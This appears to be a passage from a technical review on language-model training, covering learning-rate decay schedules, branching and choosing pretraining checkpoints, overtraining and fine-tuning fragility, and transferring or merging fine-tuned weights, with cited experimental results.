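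Replay is harder for outsiders because many developers don't publish their training data. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest using text generated by the parent model instead, but leave this to future work. Replaying a sample of old text is also not enough to preserve some abilities. The models in *Thomson* got worse at handling long documents during continued pretraining, and the developers recovered this ability through merging and post-training.

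### Why the final decay lowers the loss so quickly

Wen and colleagues explain the sharp drop during decay by picturing the loss as a valley with steep sides and a river running gently downhill along the bottom. Position in the landscape stands for the model's weights and height for its loss. Their simplest example has two weights, x across the valley and y along it:

L(x, y) = ½ · γ · x² − y

The number γ is the steepness of the sides. Each step moves y forward by the learning rate η, whatever x does. It also pulls x towards the river at x = 0, but every batch of text is a slightly different sample, and this noise throws x back up the slopes. With a constant rate, the pull and the noise balance at some typical height. For a straight river and noise that acts only across the valley, the expected loss comes to roughly:

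loss at the river after travelling η₁ + η₂ + … + η_t, plus c · η_t · σ²

Here σ² is the strength of the noise and c is a constant that grows with the number of steep directions. The distance travelled along the river depends on the sum of all the learning rates so far, so high rates help throughout the run. The height above the river depends only on the current rate. When the rate falls to a tenth, the part of the loss due to height also falls to about a tenth, which reveals the progress already made along the river.

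The team checked the picture on a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights. They took two checkpoints from the stable phase, at 20 and 25 billion tokens, and computed the loss at mixtures of their weights. The loss dipped in the middle, as expected for points on opposite slopes. When they instead lowered the learning rate from 20 billion tokens onwards, the loss fell steadily from one checkpoint to the next, as on a walk downhill.

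Wen and colleagues also propose a reason why language produces a river valley landscape. Facts with one right answer would form the river, and words with many possible continuations would form the slopes. To test this, they fine-tuned GPT-2 on invented sentences naming residents of cities. In some cities nearly everyone had the same name, and in others the names varied. Decaying the learning rate helped more where names varied (a correlation of 0.39), and a constant rate did slightly better where they didn't. The correlation is moderate, the sentences are artificial, and they call the river valley a conjecture.

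### How long to decay, and what happens without it

Recommended decay lengths differ widely. Wen and colleagues found little difference between decays of 8% and 12% of the run. In *IMU-1* (2026), on pretraining small models, a decay lasting 20% of the run matched a cosine schedule at a loss of 3.125, while 10% gave 3.234 and 30% gave 3.172. These results call for caution because the same run with no decay scored 3.188, better than with the 10% decay. Liu and colleagues found in the LLM-jp-4 tests that longer decays kept helping across the whole range they tried.

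*Puro-2B* (2026), which describes a small model trained on consumer graphics cards, reports that longer runs call for longer learning-rate decays. The model's final decay covers 960 billion of about 1,400 billion tokens, which leaves fewer pre-decay checkpoints to branch from. The developers accepted this and kept only the first third of the run open-ended. In that part, the learning rate falls slowly along a curve that doesn't depend on the run's final length.

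Starting the decay just after a loss spike typically makes the final loss worse by 0.01 or more, according to Wen and colleagues. They advise waiting until the loss has settled or going back to a checkpoint before the spike. In one of their runs, the loss spiked at 22.5 billion tokens, so they started the decay from the checkpoint at 22 billion.

A comparison in *EvoLM* suggests what a checkpoint lacks when its learning rate has not been decayed. Qi and colleagues took checkpoints at 20 and 40 billion tokens from a 160-billion-token run and compared them with models trained for exactly 20 and 40 billion tokens on a complete schedule. They tested all four on common sense and basic science, then fine-tuned each on 100,000 worked problems and tested it on the two easiest levels of the MATH competition problems. The last two columns give the share of MATH problems solved in a single attempt and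 at least once in 16 attempts.

| Model | Common sense and science | MATH level 1 (one try / 16 tries) | MATH level 2 (one try / 16 tries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion, full run | 46.43% | 2.75% / 17.85% | 3.36% / 15.10% |
| 20 billion, checkpoint | 46.07% | 2.52% / 11.44% | 1.90% / 12.64% |
| 40 billion, full run | 49.38% | 2.97% / 17.96% | 3.36% / 14.88% |
| 40 billion, checkpoint | 49.06% | 1.37% / 9.38% | 2.68% / 8.72% |

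The checkpoints score below the full run in every column. On the first tests the gap is only about a third of a point, but with 16 attempts at the level 1 problems, the 40-billion checkpoint solves barely half as many as the full run. Qi and colleagues attribute the lag to the missing learning-rate decay and to data repetition that the checkpoints had not yet reached. Decay is the more obvious cause, because under a cosine schedule the long run's learning rate would still have been at least 85% of its peak at both checkpoints.

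Decay doesn't explain everything in the table, though. The 40-billion checkpoint solves fewer problems in 16 attempts than the 20-billion one, although it had trained on twice as much text. The models also solve so few problems on the first try that the differences between their first-try scores may be due to chance.

The comparison shows that an unfinished checkpoint makes a poor stand-in for a finished smaller run. A developer who plans to train it further can supply the missing decay. For LLM-jp-4's dense model, which has about eight billion weights, Liu and colleagues split off branches from the main run and decayed only those, ending at 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 trillion tokens. Test scores rose quickly in each branch once decay began. (Whether decay makes a model harder to fine-tune afterwards is a separate dispute.)

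### Schedules made for branching

Researchers have since looked for schedules that let a run stop or branch anywhere. Ibrahim and colleagues tried infinite schedules, in which the learning rate falls to a moderate level early on, stays there across any number of datasets, and drops only when someone wants a finished model. On three successive portions of SlimPajama, models trained this way did about as well as those trained with repeated cosine cycles and hardly forgot anything between portions. All three portions came from the same collection, so this was an easy test. *Anytime Pretraining* (2026) cites later work from 2025 in which infinite schedules consistently beat repeated cosine cycles in continued pretraining. That paper and *WSM* (2025) also explore averaging checkpoints instead of decaying the learning rate.

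Wen and colleagues question whether the pre-decay checkpoint is needed. In their variant of WSD, training resumes at the full learning rate from the decayed checkpoint rather than from the stable phase. For the same total compute, this slightly outperformed ordinary WSD in most of their comparisons, because it doesn't discard the steps spent on decay. They argue that developers would also no longer need to publish a separate pre-decay checkpoint. But they kept the same data mix throughout, whereas most people who branch off want to change it. LLM-jp-4 may also have been trained this way. Liu and colleagues chose the decayed branch at 6.3 trillion tokens as the final checkpoint of the first phase, and the next phase started from the first phase's checkpoint.

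Branching also reduces the compute needed for experiments. Before that second phase, the team wanted to test five changes to its data, such as adding a mathematics collection. It started eight runs from a single checkpoint at 3.8 trillion tokens and trained each on about 210 billion more with a different combination of changes. Only the mathematics collection gave a clear gain by the team's own criteria. The eight branches took about 1.7 trillion tokens in total, while training eight models from scratch to the same point would have taken 32 trillion.

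### What a shared trunk saves

The same arithmetic applies to finished products. Suppose a developer wants three specialised models, for code, medicine and law, each trained on 10 trillion tokens. Three separate runs require 30 trillion tokens. If the models share the first 9 trillion and each then trains separately on 1 trillion more, the total is 9 + 3 × 1 = 12 trillion, a saving of 60%. In general, n models that each train on T tokens and share the first B require B + n · (T − B) tokens instead of n · T.

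| Plan for three specialised models | Total training (tokens) |
|---|---|
| Three separate runs of 10 trillion | 30 trillion |
| Trunk of 4 trillion, three branches of 6 trillion | 22 trillion |
| Trunk of 9 trillion, three branches of 1 trillion | 12 trillion |
| Finished general model of 10 trillion, continued three times for 1 trillion | 13 trillion |

The example assumes that the three models can have the same size, architecture and vocabulary, and that every token takes the same amount of compute. A branch with a longer context would need more compute per token. The example also leaves out trial runs and post-training. The trunk's learning rate must still be high at the branch point. Under a cosine schedule that is planned for 10 trillion tokens and decays to a tenth of the peak, the rate would have fallen to 12% of the peak by 9 trillion tokens, and each branch would have to warm it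 up again.

The boldest assumption is that 1 trillion specialised tokens at the end improve the model as much as training on a specialised mix from the start. *EvoLM* found that, after 160 billion tokens of general text, the benefit of extra mathematics levelled off at about 32 billion tokens. This is encouraging, but the model had only a billion weights. DeepSeek trained its coding model on a further 6 trillion tokens after a trunk of 4.2 trillion, and at that ratio the saving shrinks to about a quarter.

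Most of the saving comes from sharing the trunk, and very little from branching before the general model is finished. Finishing that model first takes only 1 trillion more tokens, and the developer then has a general model as well. Producing a general model from the 9-trillion-token trunk would take a fourth branch, which brings that total to 13 trillion too. For the same number of tokens, branching from the unfinished checkpoint has two advantages. The learning rate is still high, so no second warmup is needed, and the specialised branches can start before the general model is done.

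## Does an earlier checkpoint make a better or a worse starting point?

For learning a new task, a later checkpoint is usually the better starting point. But fine-tuning can damage skills a model already has, and in some experiments it damaged later checkpoints more. In the best-known case, fine-tuning a small model's checkpoint from three quarters of the way through training gave better results than fine-tuning the finished model. Researchers disagree about the cause. The finished model had trained on more tokens, but its learning rate had also decayed, and either could make it more sensitive to changes in its weights.

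### The OLMo-1B result

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, introduced the term catastrophic overtraining. It means that pretraining a model past some number of tokens makes it worse after fine-tuning, even though the model itself was still improving. They call that number the inflection point. To look for it, they fine-tuned six checkpoints from each of three open models:

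| Model | Weights | Checkpoints, in trillions of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 1 billion | 0.04, 0.5, 1.5, 1.9, 2.35, 3.1 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 7 billion | 0.08, 0.5, 1.9, 2.5, 3.1, 3.9 |
| Amber | 7 billion | 0.12, 0.31, 0.75, 0.94, 1.1, 1.3 |

For instruction tuning they used Anthropic-HH (180,000 instructions with preferred answers) and 200,000 examples from TULU, a larger collection. They also taught the models to answer questions about images with LLaVA, a method that connects a language model to a vision model and then fine-tunes it. For each checkpoint they tried seven learning rates for instructions, from 0.000001 to 0.0002, and five for images, and kept the one that scored best on the new task. They measured instruction following with AlpacaEval, in which a judge model picks the better of two answers, and general ability with standard benchmarks such as ARC (school science questions)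 and PIQA (everyday physical common sense).

Before fine-tuning, OLMo-1B improved on every benchmark until the end of pretraining. After fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, the checkpoint at 3.1 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval and about 2% lower on ARC than the one at 2.35 trillion. Overall, the last checkpoint performed about as well as the one at 1.5 trillion, so the second half of pretraining brought no benefit that survived fine-tuning. Image training gave a more mixed result. Scores on image questions kept rising with more pretraining, but later checkpoints lost more of their general ability, and on PIQA they ended up scoring lower than earlier ones.

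Springer and colleagues averaged three fine-tuning runs per checkpoint, so their results are less likely to be a fluke of fine-tuning. But the drop for OLMo-1B appears only at the last of six checkpoints from a single pretraining run. They put the inflection point at about 2.5 trillion tokens, though it could lie anywhere between the last two checkpoints. Using the same procedure, they found no drop in the 7-billion-weight OLMo model up to three trillion tokens. In summarizing these experiments, they name only OLMo-1B as showing the effect and don't mention Amber, so their claim that the effect "emerges consistently across a range of models and tasks" is too strong for models of this size.

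### Why more training might make weights fragile

Checkpoints from one run differ in learning rate as well as in how many tokens they have trained on. To remove the difference in learning rate, Springer and colleagues trained their own models, with 15 to 90 million weights, on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and decayed the learning rate to zero in every run. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the finished weights and measured perplexity on ordinary web text.

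The more pretraining a model had, the more the noise raised its perplexity. At first the benefit of extra pretraining outweighed this, so perplexity after the noise still fell. Beyond a certain amount of pretraining, it rose again. With larger noise, the rise began after less pretraining. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern, and a higher rate had the same effect as larger noise.

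In practice, a developer picks the learning rate that works best for the new task. When the team did this for its 30-million-weight model, longer pretraining still eventually worsened perplexity on web text for four of six tasks, including mathematics and Python code. It also worsened performance on the new task itself for two of the six. A lower rate protects old skills but may be too low to learn the task. Whether overtraining appears therefore depends on how the best rate changes as pretraining gets longer. If that rate falls quickly enough, extra pretraining keeps helping.

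Springer and colleagues also analysed a model simple enough to solve on paper. Its output is y = W₁W₂x, where W₁ and W₂ are d × d weight matrices, and pretraining moves their product towards a target matrix. The target consists of independent features with strengths σ₁ > σ₂ > σ₃ > …. Starting from small weights, the model learns these features one at a time, strongest first.

Learning feature n removes an error of σₙ². But it also makes the weights larger, and noise in one matrix gets multiplied by the weights of the other. If noise with variance γ² hits every weight, then learning feature n changes the expected loss by at least:

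2dγ² · σₙ − σₙ²

Suppose 2dγ² is 0.2. Learning a strong feature with σ = 1 removes an error of 1 and adds 0.2 of noise damage, so the total error falls. Learning a weak feature with σ = 0.1 removes only 0.01 and adds 0.02, so the total error rises. The inflection point comes when the remaining features have σ below 2dγ².

For fine-tuning, they gave the model a new target with the same features at different strengths, sₙ. Fine-tuning moves each feature that the model has already learned from σₙ towards sₙ, while a feature it has not learned stays at zero. In the ideal case, the error that feature n then causes on the original pretraining task is:

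- σₙ² if the parent had not learned the feature
- (sₙ − σₙ)² if the parent had learned it

Having learned the feature is therefore a disadvantage whenever sₙ is more than twice σₙ. A penalty for moving away from the parent's weights can delay the inflection point, but the model then learns the new task less well.

In this ideal case, the early parent does better only on the old task. On the new task, each feature it never learned leaves an error of sₙ², which a later parent can reduce to nearly zero. The theory fits the image experiments, where the new skill improved and old skills suffered, but it doesn't explain why OLMo-1B also became worse at following instructions, the skill the team was trying to teach it.

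### Experiments in which the later checkpoint won

In *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, Gupta, Thérien and colleagues (2023) compared the final checkpoint of a Pythia model with 410 million weights to two earlier ones, and found that the final checkpoint gave the lowest loss on both the original training data, the Pile, and the new data, SlimPajama. They had raised the learning rate again and continued training each checkpoint on up to 297 billion tokens of SlimPajama. They had expected the earlier checkpoints to adapt better because those were less settled, but concluded that the model had not lost its ability to adapt during pretraining.

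The test conditions favoured the later checkpoint, though, because the two collections overlap, so extra training on the Pile was also training on some of the text in SlimPajama. Gupta and colleagues warn that a larger change of data, such as a new language, might give a different result. The model had also trained on only about 730 tokens per weight, whereas OLMo-1B had trained on more than 2,000 before its results dropped.

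Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a more recent experiment. Before building Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, the company tested whether continued pretraining on code would still improve a model's performance after reinforcement learning. It made three versions of Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, a model with about 30 billion weights, using small, medium and large amounts of continued pretraining. It then fine-tuned each version briefly on the same data and put all three through an identical reinforcement-learning run. The versions with lower loss on Cursor's own code earned higher rewards after the same number of steps.

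This result supports doing more training before reinforcement learning, provided the training data resembles the final task. It is weaker evidence about branching early from a general run, because all three versions started from a finished Qwen model and differed only in how much code they were then trained on. Three versions are enough to show a trend, but not where it might reverse. The rewards measured only coding, so they would not reveal any loss of other skills, though such a loss may hardly matter to a company that wants a model only for coding.

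### Which tasks gain from fine-tuning, and when

The best branch point also depends on the task. In *Amuro & Char*, Sun and Dredze (2024) fine-tuned checkpoints from across OLMo-1B's pretraining on single tasks, with 6,000 examples each, and separately on a general mix of instructions. The tasks fell into two groups.

On some benchmarks, such as HellaSwag, the model improved early in pretraining and levelled off by about step 342,000, or 1.4 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning did not help on these benchmarks at any checkpoint, even the early ones where the model still did badly. A developer who needs the skills they test has to get them from pretraining, so a very early checkpoint is a poor choice.

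On other tasks, such as MNLI (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) and XSum (summarizing a news article in one sentence), the model showed no progress during pretraining. Fine-tuning produced large gains on these tasks at every checkpoint, but later checkpoints ended up with better scores, even though all had started from about the same level. Pretraining had evidently taught the model something useful for these tasks that it could not use before fine-tuning.

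The extra benefit shrank after about step 424,000, or 1.8 trillion tokens. Sun and Dredze conclude that stopping pretraining early need not hurt the fine-tuned model, but that the right stopping point is hard to find without fine-tuning some checkpoints. They also say that earlier checkpoints gain more from fine-tuning, which seems to conflict with their observation that later checkpoints start level with earlier ones and score higher after fine-tuning.

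Fine-tuning also caused forgetting, and the kind of task mattered more than the checkpoint's age. Models that Sun and Dredze fine-tuned on classification lost an average of 61% of their performance on tasks that require writing text. Models fine-tuned on writing tasks performed almost the same on classification as before. Both patterns held throughout pretraining. Very early checkpoints did well only when the test questions had the same format as the fine-tuning examples, while later ones could also follow a plainly worded instruction.

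An older experiment on BERT, a model that analyses text instead of writing it, shows that some tasks need little pretraining. In *Subspace Chronicles*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned versions of BERT from five points in a run of two million steps. Models fine-tuned from the checkpoint at 20,000 steps, 1% of the run, reached 90 to 95% of the final score on most tasks. Labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on worked as well from random weights as from a finished model. Question answering became usable only after 20,000 steps, and the analysis of sentence structure kept improving to the last step. An early checkpoint may therefore be good enough for simple labelling, which is useful for languages with little text, but the experiment gives no reason to prefer one when a finished model is available.

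### Tokens or learning-rate decay?

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that learning-rate decay causes more of the damage than the number of tokens does. They explain this by sharpness, which is how steeply the loss curves upwards around the model's current weights. In a sharp region, a small change to the weights can raise the loss a lot.

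A simple case shows why decay could lead a model into sharper regions. Take a single weight x with the loss ½ · h · x², where h is the sharpness. A training step with learning rate η gives:

new x = (1 − ηh) · x

If h is greater than 2/η, every step overshoots so far that x moves further from the minimum. A high learning rate therefore keeps training out of very sharp regions. When the rate falls to a tenth, the limit of 2/η rises tenfold, and the model can settle in sharper regions than before. If a developer then fine-tunes the model at too high a rate, the updates overshoot again and disturb what it had learned. Language models train with more complicated optimisers and on noisy batches, so this exact limit may not apply to them.

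Rofin and colleagues estimated sharpness in checkpoints of five models by adding noise to the weights and measuring how much the predictions changed. In SmolLM3 (three billion weights) and Apertus (eight billion), which were both trained at a constant learning rate that later decayed, sharpness stayed flat during the constant phase and rose steeply once the decay began. Forgetting in fine-tuned SmolLM3 checkpoints also jumped at the start of the decay. If the number of training tokens alone caused the forgetting, it should have increased throughout the long constant phase.

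The timing is suggestive, but Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prove cause and effect. Developers often change the data mix when decay begins, and a new mix could also affect how much a model forgets. In small-scale experiments by Springer and colleagues, models with more pretraining were more fragile even though the learning rate had fully decayed in all of them. Decay could still be the cause, because they used a cosine schedule, where a run 32 times longer also spends 32 times as many steps at low learning rates.

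Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, training otherwise identical models of one and eight billion weights with and without decay. They fine-tuned each model on a mix of instructions, trying a wide range of learning rates, and averaged its scores for instruction following, academic knowledge and truthfulness. Before fine-tuning, the undecayed models were behind the best decayed ones by 1.7 points at the smaller size and 0.8 at the larger. Afterwards they were ahead by 0.3 and 1.1 points. They report that the advantage also held in a run of two trillion tokens.

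They then repeated the experiment, adding a mid-training stage on selected data between pretraining and fine-tuning. Each cell in the table gives the scores before and after fine-tuning, as differences in points from the best result with any decay.

| Pretraining rate | Mid-training rate | 1 billion weights (before / after) | 8 billion weights (before / after) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Constant | −0.1 / +0.8 | −2.1 / +1.1 |
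| Constant | Decayed | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / −1.4 |
| Decayed at the end (WSD) | Constant | −1.5 / −0.5 | −5.0 / 0.0 |
| Decayed at the end (WSD) | Decayed | −1.7 / −1.3 | −5.6 / −1.1 |
| Cosine | Constant | −2.4 / −2.9 | −8.0 / −3.5 |
| Cosine | Decayed | −3.1 / −3.7 | −10.1 / −4.1 |

In every pair, mid-training without decay gave a better model after fine-tuning. This was also true with a linear schedule, and the gain across all eight pairs was 0.6 to 2.5 points. This is the best evidence here that decay itself matters, because the number of tokens was the same throughout. The large gaps between the constant and cosine rows are less informative, because the cosine models entered mid-training at a tenth of the peak learning rate and stayed there or went lower. That gave them less chance to learn from the new data, and a developer could have raised the rate again.

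Decay may still be useful despite these results. Fine-tuning usually runs at a lower learning rate than pretraining, so it may give an undecayed model much of the settling it missed. The effect of skipping decay may also vary by task, since undecayed checkpoints in *EvoLM* solved fewer mathematics problems after fine-tuning than models that had completed the schedule.

### Do larger models show the effect?

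Yano and colleagues found a larger benefit from skipping decay at eight billion weights than at one billion, so the benefit does not appear to shrink with size over this range. There is much less evidence that training on more tokens causes a drop in models of this size, given the negative result for OLMo at seven billion weights.

That model may not have trained for long enough. OLMo-1B's results dropped somewhere after 2,350 tokens per weight, while a 7-billion-weight model has had only about 430 per weight after three trillion tokens. If this ratio determines when the drop begins, the larger model would not reach that point until about 16 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues leave open whether the drop would appear with a larger token budget, and their experiments don't establish that the ratio determines when it begins.

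### Starting reinforcement learning early

For reinforcement learning, the parent has to succeed at least some of the time. Cursor's method, like many others, has the model attempt each problem several times and compares the results within the group. If the reward is simply pass or fail, a group in which every attempt fails teaches the model nothing, and neither does one in which every attempt succeeds. For a problem that the model solves with probability p, the chance that a group of k attempts contains both outcomes is:

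1 − (1 − p)ᵏ − pᵏ

With 16 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 81% when the success rate per attempt is 10%, 15% when it is 1%, and under 2% when it is 0.1%. A parent that is one-tenth as likely to succeed can therefore need up to ten times as many attempts to get the same amount of useful feedback.

The average success rate is misleading because real problems vary in difficulty. The 40-billion-token checkpoint in *EvoLM* solved 1.4% of the easiest competition problems on a single try. If those problems had all been equally hard, it should have solved about 20% of them at least once in 16 tries, but it solved only 9%. More than nine in ten groups of 16 tries would therefore have produced no signal.

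How early reinforcement learning can start therefore depends more on the checkpoint's success rate on the intended problems than on its token count. Brief fine-tuning on worked examples can raise that rate, and Cursor fine-tuned its Qwen versions before reinforcement learning. Easier problems help too. Springer and colleagues left the question of whether overtraining also affects reinforcement learning to future work.

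### Unfinished checkpoints as teachers

Distillation leaves the teacher's weights unchanged, so fragile weights are no reason to prefer an earlier checkpoint as the teacher. The advantage of an earlier checkpoint is that distillation can start before the teacher finishes training, as it did with Meta's Behemoth.

Cursor used an intermediate checkpoint in a similar way for part of Composer 2. It added extra layers that guess several tokens ahead, so that the main model could check the guesses together instead of producing tokens one at a time. Cursor took a checkpoint from the middle of its continued pretraining and trained the new layers on top of it to match the main model's probabilities for every possible next token. In the last two stages, on long texts and coding tasks, it trained the new layers and the main model together. Errors learned from the unfinished checkpoint did less harm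 than they might have elsewhere, because the extra layers could adjust as the main model changed.

### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in how long the later training lasted and in what the researchers measured afterwards:

| Experiment | Later training | Effect of a later parent on the new task | Effect on retained skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Springer and colleagues, OLMo-1B, instructions | Up to 200,000 examples | Better, then worse after about 2.5 trillion tokens | Better, then worse |
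| Springer and colleagues, OLMo-1B, images | LLaVA fine-tuning | Better | More forgetting |
| Sun and Dredze, OLMo-1B | 6,000 examples per task | Better or no change | Little difference |
| Gupta and colleagues, Pythia | Up to 297 billion tokens | Better | Better |
| Cursor, Qwen | Short fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | Better with more training on code | – |

In these five experiments, a later parent did worse on the new task only when OLMo-1B was learning to follow instructions. The small models that Springer and colleagues trained themselves also did worse on two of six new tasks after long pretraining. But most of the evidence for an earlier parent is about how well the model keeps its existing skills, so it matters to a developer who wants to add a skill to a general assistant and matters little to one who wants a narrow tool.

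The length of the later training probably also matters. A few hundred thousand examples are enough to disturb a model's weights but too few for it to relearn much of what it lost. Over hundreds of billions of tokens, it can recover much of the general ability that the new data also requires, helped by what the parent already knew. Gupta and colleagues continued training for almost as long as the original run, on similar text. If the new data had been very different, the model would have had less chance to relearn its old skills, and a long run could have erased more of them.

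The learning rate may explain why two teams reached different conclusions from the same OLMo-1B run. Sun and Dredze used a rate of 0.000002 for instruction tuning, close to the bottom of the range that Springer and colleagues tried. Springer and colleagues chose their rate only by its score on the new task. In their small-scale experiments, higher rates tended to improve performance on the new task but harm old skills.

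Rofin and colleagues tested this trade-off on four models with a billion weights each. They compared fine-tuned models that had reached the same loss on the training examples, so that none had an advantage from learning them better. The models fine-tuned at lower learning rates kept more of their general ability. The team recommends the lowest rate that still gives good results on the new task. However, they measured only the training loss on that task, so their experiments don't show how low that rate is.

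### Choosing a checkpoint with trial runs

Scores from before fine-tuning are a cheap way to rule out weak candidates. Cursor chose Kimi K2.5 partly on its loss on the company's own code and on tests of coding knowledge. But the experiments by Yano and colleagues show that fine-tuning can reverse a ranking when the candidates are close. Short trials are a better way to make the final choice:

1. Choose one test for the new task and one for the skills that the derived model has to keep. Set a minimum score for the second test before seeing any results.
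2. Pick three or four candidates, including the finished model and, if the developer has published one, the last checkpoint before decay. An earlier checkpoint is worth adding if the finished model has trained on thousands of tokens per weight.
3. Train every candidate on the same small sample of the intended data at about five learning rates. A single rate for all of them would be unfair, because a more fragile parent may need a lower one. If the plan is a long run of continued pretraining, end each trial with a short decay, since undecayed models look worse than they are.
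4. Compare the candidates at equal scores on the new task and see which has kept more of its other skills. Comparing only the best score for each candidate would reward high learning rates and hide the forgetting.
5. Repeat the best two with different random seeds. The differences in these studies are often only one to three points, which chance can produce in a single run.
6. Train the best two for several times longer. If their order changes, the short trials were too short to predict the full run.

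A model that will go on to reinforcement learning needs one more check after step 3. Each fine-tuned candidate attempts every problem in a sample of the intended problems 16 times, and the developer counts the problems with both successes and failures.

The trials take little compute compared with pretraining. If the full fine-tuning set has 200,000 examples and each trial uses 20,000, testing four candidates at five learning rates takes 400,000 examples. Running two more seeds for the best two takes another 80,000. Together, these trials use 2.4 times as much compute as the final fine-tuning, not counting the longer trials in step 6. For continued pretraining on hundreds of billions of tokens, trials a tenth as long would take a lot of compute, so a developer would have to test fewer candidates or run much shorter trials. If the results don't clearly favor one candidate, the finished model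 is the safer choice, because the developer can check the derived model against its published test scores.

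## What do models built from the same checkpoint still have in common?

When two developers fine-tune the same checkpoint on different data, the two sets of weights often stay close enough that averaging them produces a working model. Averaging two models that started from different random weights usually produces a useless one. Developers use the closeness between models with a shared origin to copy fine-tuning from one checkpoint to another and to merge checkpoints of a single run. A shared origin can also make it easier for an unwanted trait to pass between models, even through data unrelated to the trait. It also leaves traces that a third party can use to test whether two models are related.

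### When averaging works

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, which respond to patterns in the text. The order of the units is arbitrary, because shuffling them along with their incoming and outgoing weights doesn't change the model's answers. Two models with different random starts may therefore learn similar patterns but keep them in different places, so averaging the models mixes unrelated weights. Models built from the same checkpoint start with every unit in the same place.

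Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, measured how much training two models have to share before averaging works. They trained an image classifier for k steps, made two copies, and finished training both on the same images, but in different random orders and with different random alterations to the images. They then mixed the two sets of finished weights, W₁ and W₂, in varying proportions:

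W(α) = α · W₁ + (1 − α) · W₂, for α between 0 and 1

The error barrier is the highest error along this line minus the average error of the two models:

barrier = max error(W(α)) − ½ · (error(W₁) + error(W₂))

If both models misclassify 8% of the images and the worst mixture misclassifies 9%, the barrier is one percentage point. Two models are linearly mode connected if the barrier is close to zero. Frankle and colleagues tried 30 values of α and counted two models as connected if the barrier was below two percentage points. *Model Merging* (2026) defines the barrier using loss instead of error.

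When the copies shared only their random starting weights, averaging failed for every network except the smallest, and the worst mixtures did no better than random guessing. Averaging worked after a short period of shared training. This took 3% of the run for ResNet-20 and 1.5% for VGG-16, which both classify small photographs. It took 20% for ResNet-50 and 16% for Inception-v3, which were trained on the much larger ImageNet collection. Copies made later have less time to drift apart, which could also explain the improvement, so the team repeated the test on ResNet-20 and VGG-16 and trained every copy for a full-length run after the split. The results were the same.

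We can infer little from these percentages about when a language model reaches the same point. Frankle and colleagues studied only image classifiers, and they always trained both copies on the same images, whereas derived models usually train on different data. Wen and colleagues mixed GPT-2 checkpoints without a rise in loss, which is closer to the case here, but those checkpoints were only five billion tokens apart.

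### Copying fine-tuning to another checkpoint

Fine-tuning normally has to start again whenever a developer switches to a new parent. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, tried to avoid this with simple arithmetic. They subtracted a parent's weights m_s from those of its fine-tuned version m′_s and added the difference to another parent m_t:

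Δ_s = m′_s − m_s

m′_t ≈ m_t + Δ_s

The difference in weights that instruction tuning makes to one model can be added to another without any training. This worked well between the eight-billion-weight versions of Meta's Llama 3.0 and 3.1. Adding the difference from Llama 3.0's instruction tuning to the Llama 3.1 base model raised its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 36.4% to 83.3%, compared with 80.5% for Meta's own instruction-tuned Llama 3.1. Mathematics transferred less well. On the MATH competition problems, the combined model scored 29.9%, up from 19.3%, but Meta's version scored 50.3%. The IFEval result suggests that the two base models share an ancestor, because adding the difference would make little sense if their hidden units were arranged differently.

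To find out when the method works, Lin and colleagues tested it on five checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B. Three come from the main stage of pretraining, at 300,000 steps (M1), 600,000 steps (M2) and the end of the stage at 929,000 steps (M3). The other two come from the short second stage on selected data, at 6,000 steps (M4) and the end of the stage at 12,000 steps (M5). They fine-tuned each checkpoint on the same 220,000 mathematics examples, then added the resulting difference in weights to each of the other checkpoints. Each cell shows the GSM8K score followed by the MATH500 score, both in percent.

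| Target | Unchanged | + Δ1 | + Δ2 | + Δ3 | + Δ4 | + Δ5 | Fine-tuned directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 13.2 / 14.6 | – | 19.0 / 7.6 | 14.3 / 8.0 | 11.8 / 7.8 | 11.9 / 8.0 | 45.1 / 13.4 |
| M2 | 19.4 / 11.6 | 26.6 / 8.8 | – | 25.0 / 9.4 | 18.0 / 8.0 | 16.0 / 7.4 | 50.7 / 17.6 |
| M3 | 24.4 / 11.4 | 32.0 / 17.8 | 39.8 / 12.6 | – | 22.6 / 9.8 | 24.0 / 11.2 | 60.4 / 21.6 |
| M4 | 64.5 / 11.6 | 27.5 / 19.2 | 25.9 / 14.6 | 68.6 / 23.4 | – | 72.9 / 30.6 | 75.7 / 31.4 |
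| M5 | 65.5 / 16.6 | 19.6 / 15.6 | 17.3 / 14.4 | 70.3 / 27.8 | 77.1 / 34.2 | – | 75.5 / 33.0 |

Copying worked about as well as fine-tuning between M4 and M5. M5 scored slightly higher on both tests with the difference from M4 than after its own fine-tuning. Copying mostly failed between the main stage and the second stage, except that M4 and M5 both gained from M3's difference. The difference from M1 cut M5's GSM8K score from 65.5% to 19.6%, and M3 gained nothing from the differences from M4 or M5.

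Lin and colleagues conclude that transfer works best between checkpoints in the same linearly connected region, and that M1, M2 and M3 form one group within which transfer helps. The GSM8K results support this grouping, but the MATH500 results don't, because every difference the team added to M1 or M2 lowered its score. The team also inferred the linear connection from how well transfer worked instead of measuring the barrier between checkpoints, so the experiment can't confirm that the connection causes better transfer.

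The number of steps between two checkpoints is a poor guide too. M2 is 329,000 steps from M3 and 335,000 from M4, yet adding its difference raised M3's GSM8K score by 15 points and lowered M4's by 39. The switch to the second stage seems to matter much more than the distance, since it brought new data and a falling learning rate. Closeness of any kind is also the same in both directions, so it can't explain why M4 gained four points from M3's difference while M3 lost two from M4's. Lin and colleagues suggest that a target has to be good enough at mathematics to use the added difference.

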